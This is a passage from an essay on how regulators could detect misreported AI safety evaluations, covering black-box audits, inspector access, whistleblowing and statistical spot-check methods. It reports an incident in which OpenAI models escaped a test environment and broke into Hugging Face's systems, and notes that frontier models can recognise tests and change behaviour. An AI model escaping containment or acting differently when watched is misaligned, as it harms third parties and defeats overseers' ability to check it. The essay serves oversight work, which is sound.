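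Outsiders can sometimes find a fault in a model just by querying it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested this on eight models that predict patients' outcomes, each altered to reverse the effect of one factor, such as age. A language model that could only query these models found seven of the reversals in all three attempts and never found the eighth, while a purpose-written script found all eight. These prediction models are much simpler than a frontier AI model, and they cannot recognise a test and change their behaviour.

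Outsiders can also notice when a promised document is missing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. But it would be much harder for a watchdog to notice that a published assessment had left out one bad result.

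Employees who can easily find another job may be more willing to report wrongdoing, and former employees still know what they learned on the job. But in the cases that Beri and Baker (2026) studied, 57% to 67% of whistleblowers faced retaliation, 43% to 57% suffered career damage, and only 13% reported anonymously. These figures cover only people who spoke up, so they don't measure how many stayed silent.

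### Why detection might be lower for AI

Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with detailed rules, but AI auditors have no comparable standards for a proper evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for working with outside assessors as being at an early stage. Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out a model's capabilities, is especially hard to prove without an agreed minimum.

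AI companies also change their systems much faster than most regulated firms do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Inspections can be slow by comparison. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, in which one evaluator spent three weeks testing only part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The evaluator did find several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

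Inspectors still depend on developers for most of their access. In July and August 2026, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, even though the incident was already public and OpenAI had agreed to the investigation. A developer trying to hide a violation would presumably give investigators less access than OpenAI did.

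Skilled inspectors are scarce too. The OpenAI investigation took six days on site instead of the planned two and covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. The investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Existing regulators may have even less capacity. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that privacy and consumer protection agencies probably lack the AI expertise to investigate complaints about misleading disclosures of training data. Evaluation reports are at least as technical as those disclosures.

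Even the victims of an AI incident may not notice it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed break-ins dating back to April, which it had looked for only after a competitor's disclosure. According to Brinsa's *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026), the two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. If Anthropic had concealed the incidents, outsiders might never have learned of them.

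Because there are few AI developers, a regulator could inspect a large share of them, and good logs would make false scores easier to recognise. But the developer usually controls access, and inspecting more developers doesn't make up for a missing record. Detection rates could therefore be fairly high for false scores that outsiders can re-test. Hidden internal results are probably more like the offshore accounts than ordinary tax evasion, at least until inspectors can search a developer's systems without relying on the developer to choose the files.

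### How regulators could measure the rate

A regulator could measure much of this instead of guessing, by re-running evaluations at random, planting discrepancies and commissioning two independent audits.

Charnock and colleagues discuss unannounced, randomised spot checks as one kind of review. The developer would know the agreed period in which a review could happen but not exactly when, so it would have less opportunity to prepare documents or coach staff. However, inspectors would still need vetting and secure equipment, and developers may refuse to accept surprise visits voluntarily.

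A regulator could use such visits to pick evaluations at random and re-score them from the original transcripts. Suppose it checks 200 evaluations and finds 8 misreports, of which ordinary oversight had already caught 2. That gives ordinary oversight an estimated detection rate of 25%, but with only 8 misreports the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 65%. The estimate also covers only misreports that re-scoring can reveal. Developers would have to log every run automatically, because the regulator can't pick a run that is missing from the log.

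Regulators could estimate auditors' find rate by giving them copies of real evaluation files with a known number of altered results. If auditors found 10 of 20 alterations, the estimated rate would be 50%, with an interval of 27% to 73%. If they found 50 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 40% and 60%.

Some files should contain no alterations, so that the test also measures false alarms. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that audit reports state both rates together wherever someone has measured them. This kind of test measures only recognition, because the auditors receive the decisive records. Testing access as well would require a few senior people at the developer to hide a fictitious bad result in the company's real systems and let the inspectors look for it. They would also need to keep a sealed list of what they had planted, so that nobody later relied on the fictitious result.

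Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent analysis of audit quality. Such an oversight body could commission a second audit for a random sample of cases, without showing the new auditor what the first one found.

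A capture-recapture estimate from the two sets of findings will be too low if the auditors share blind spots, but planted discrepancies can reveal those blind spots. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) tested two programs, written separately from the same plan, that check the records of an AI evaluation. The test used 38 planted violations, 34 of which changed records that both programs read. Regulators could test human auditors in the same way. If two auditors each found 70 of 100 planted discrepancies and their misses were independent, both would miss about 9. If both missed the same 20, the regulator would know that they shared a weakness and could choose a second auditor who uses different methods and a different AI model.
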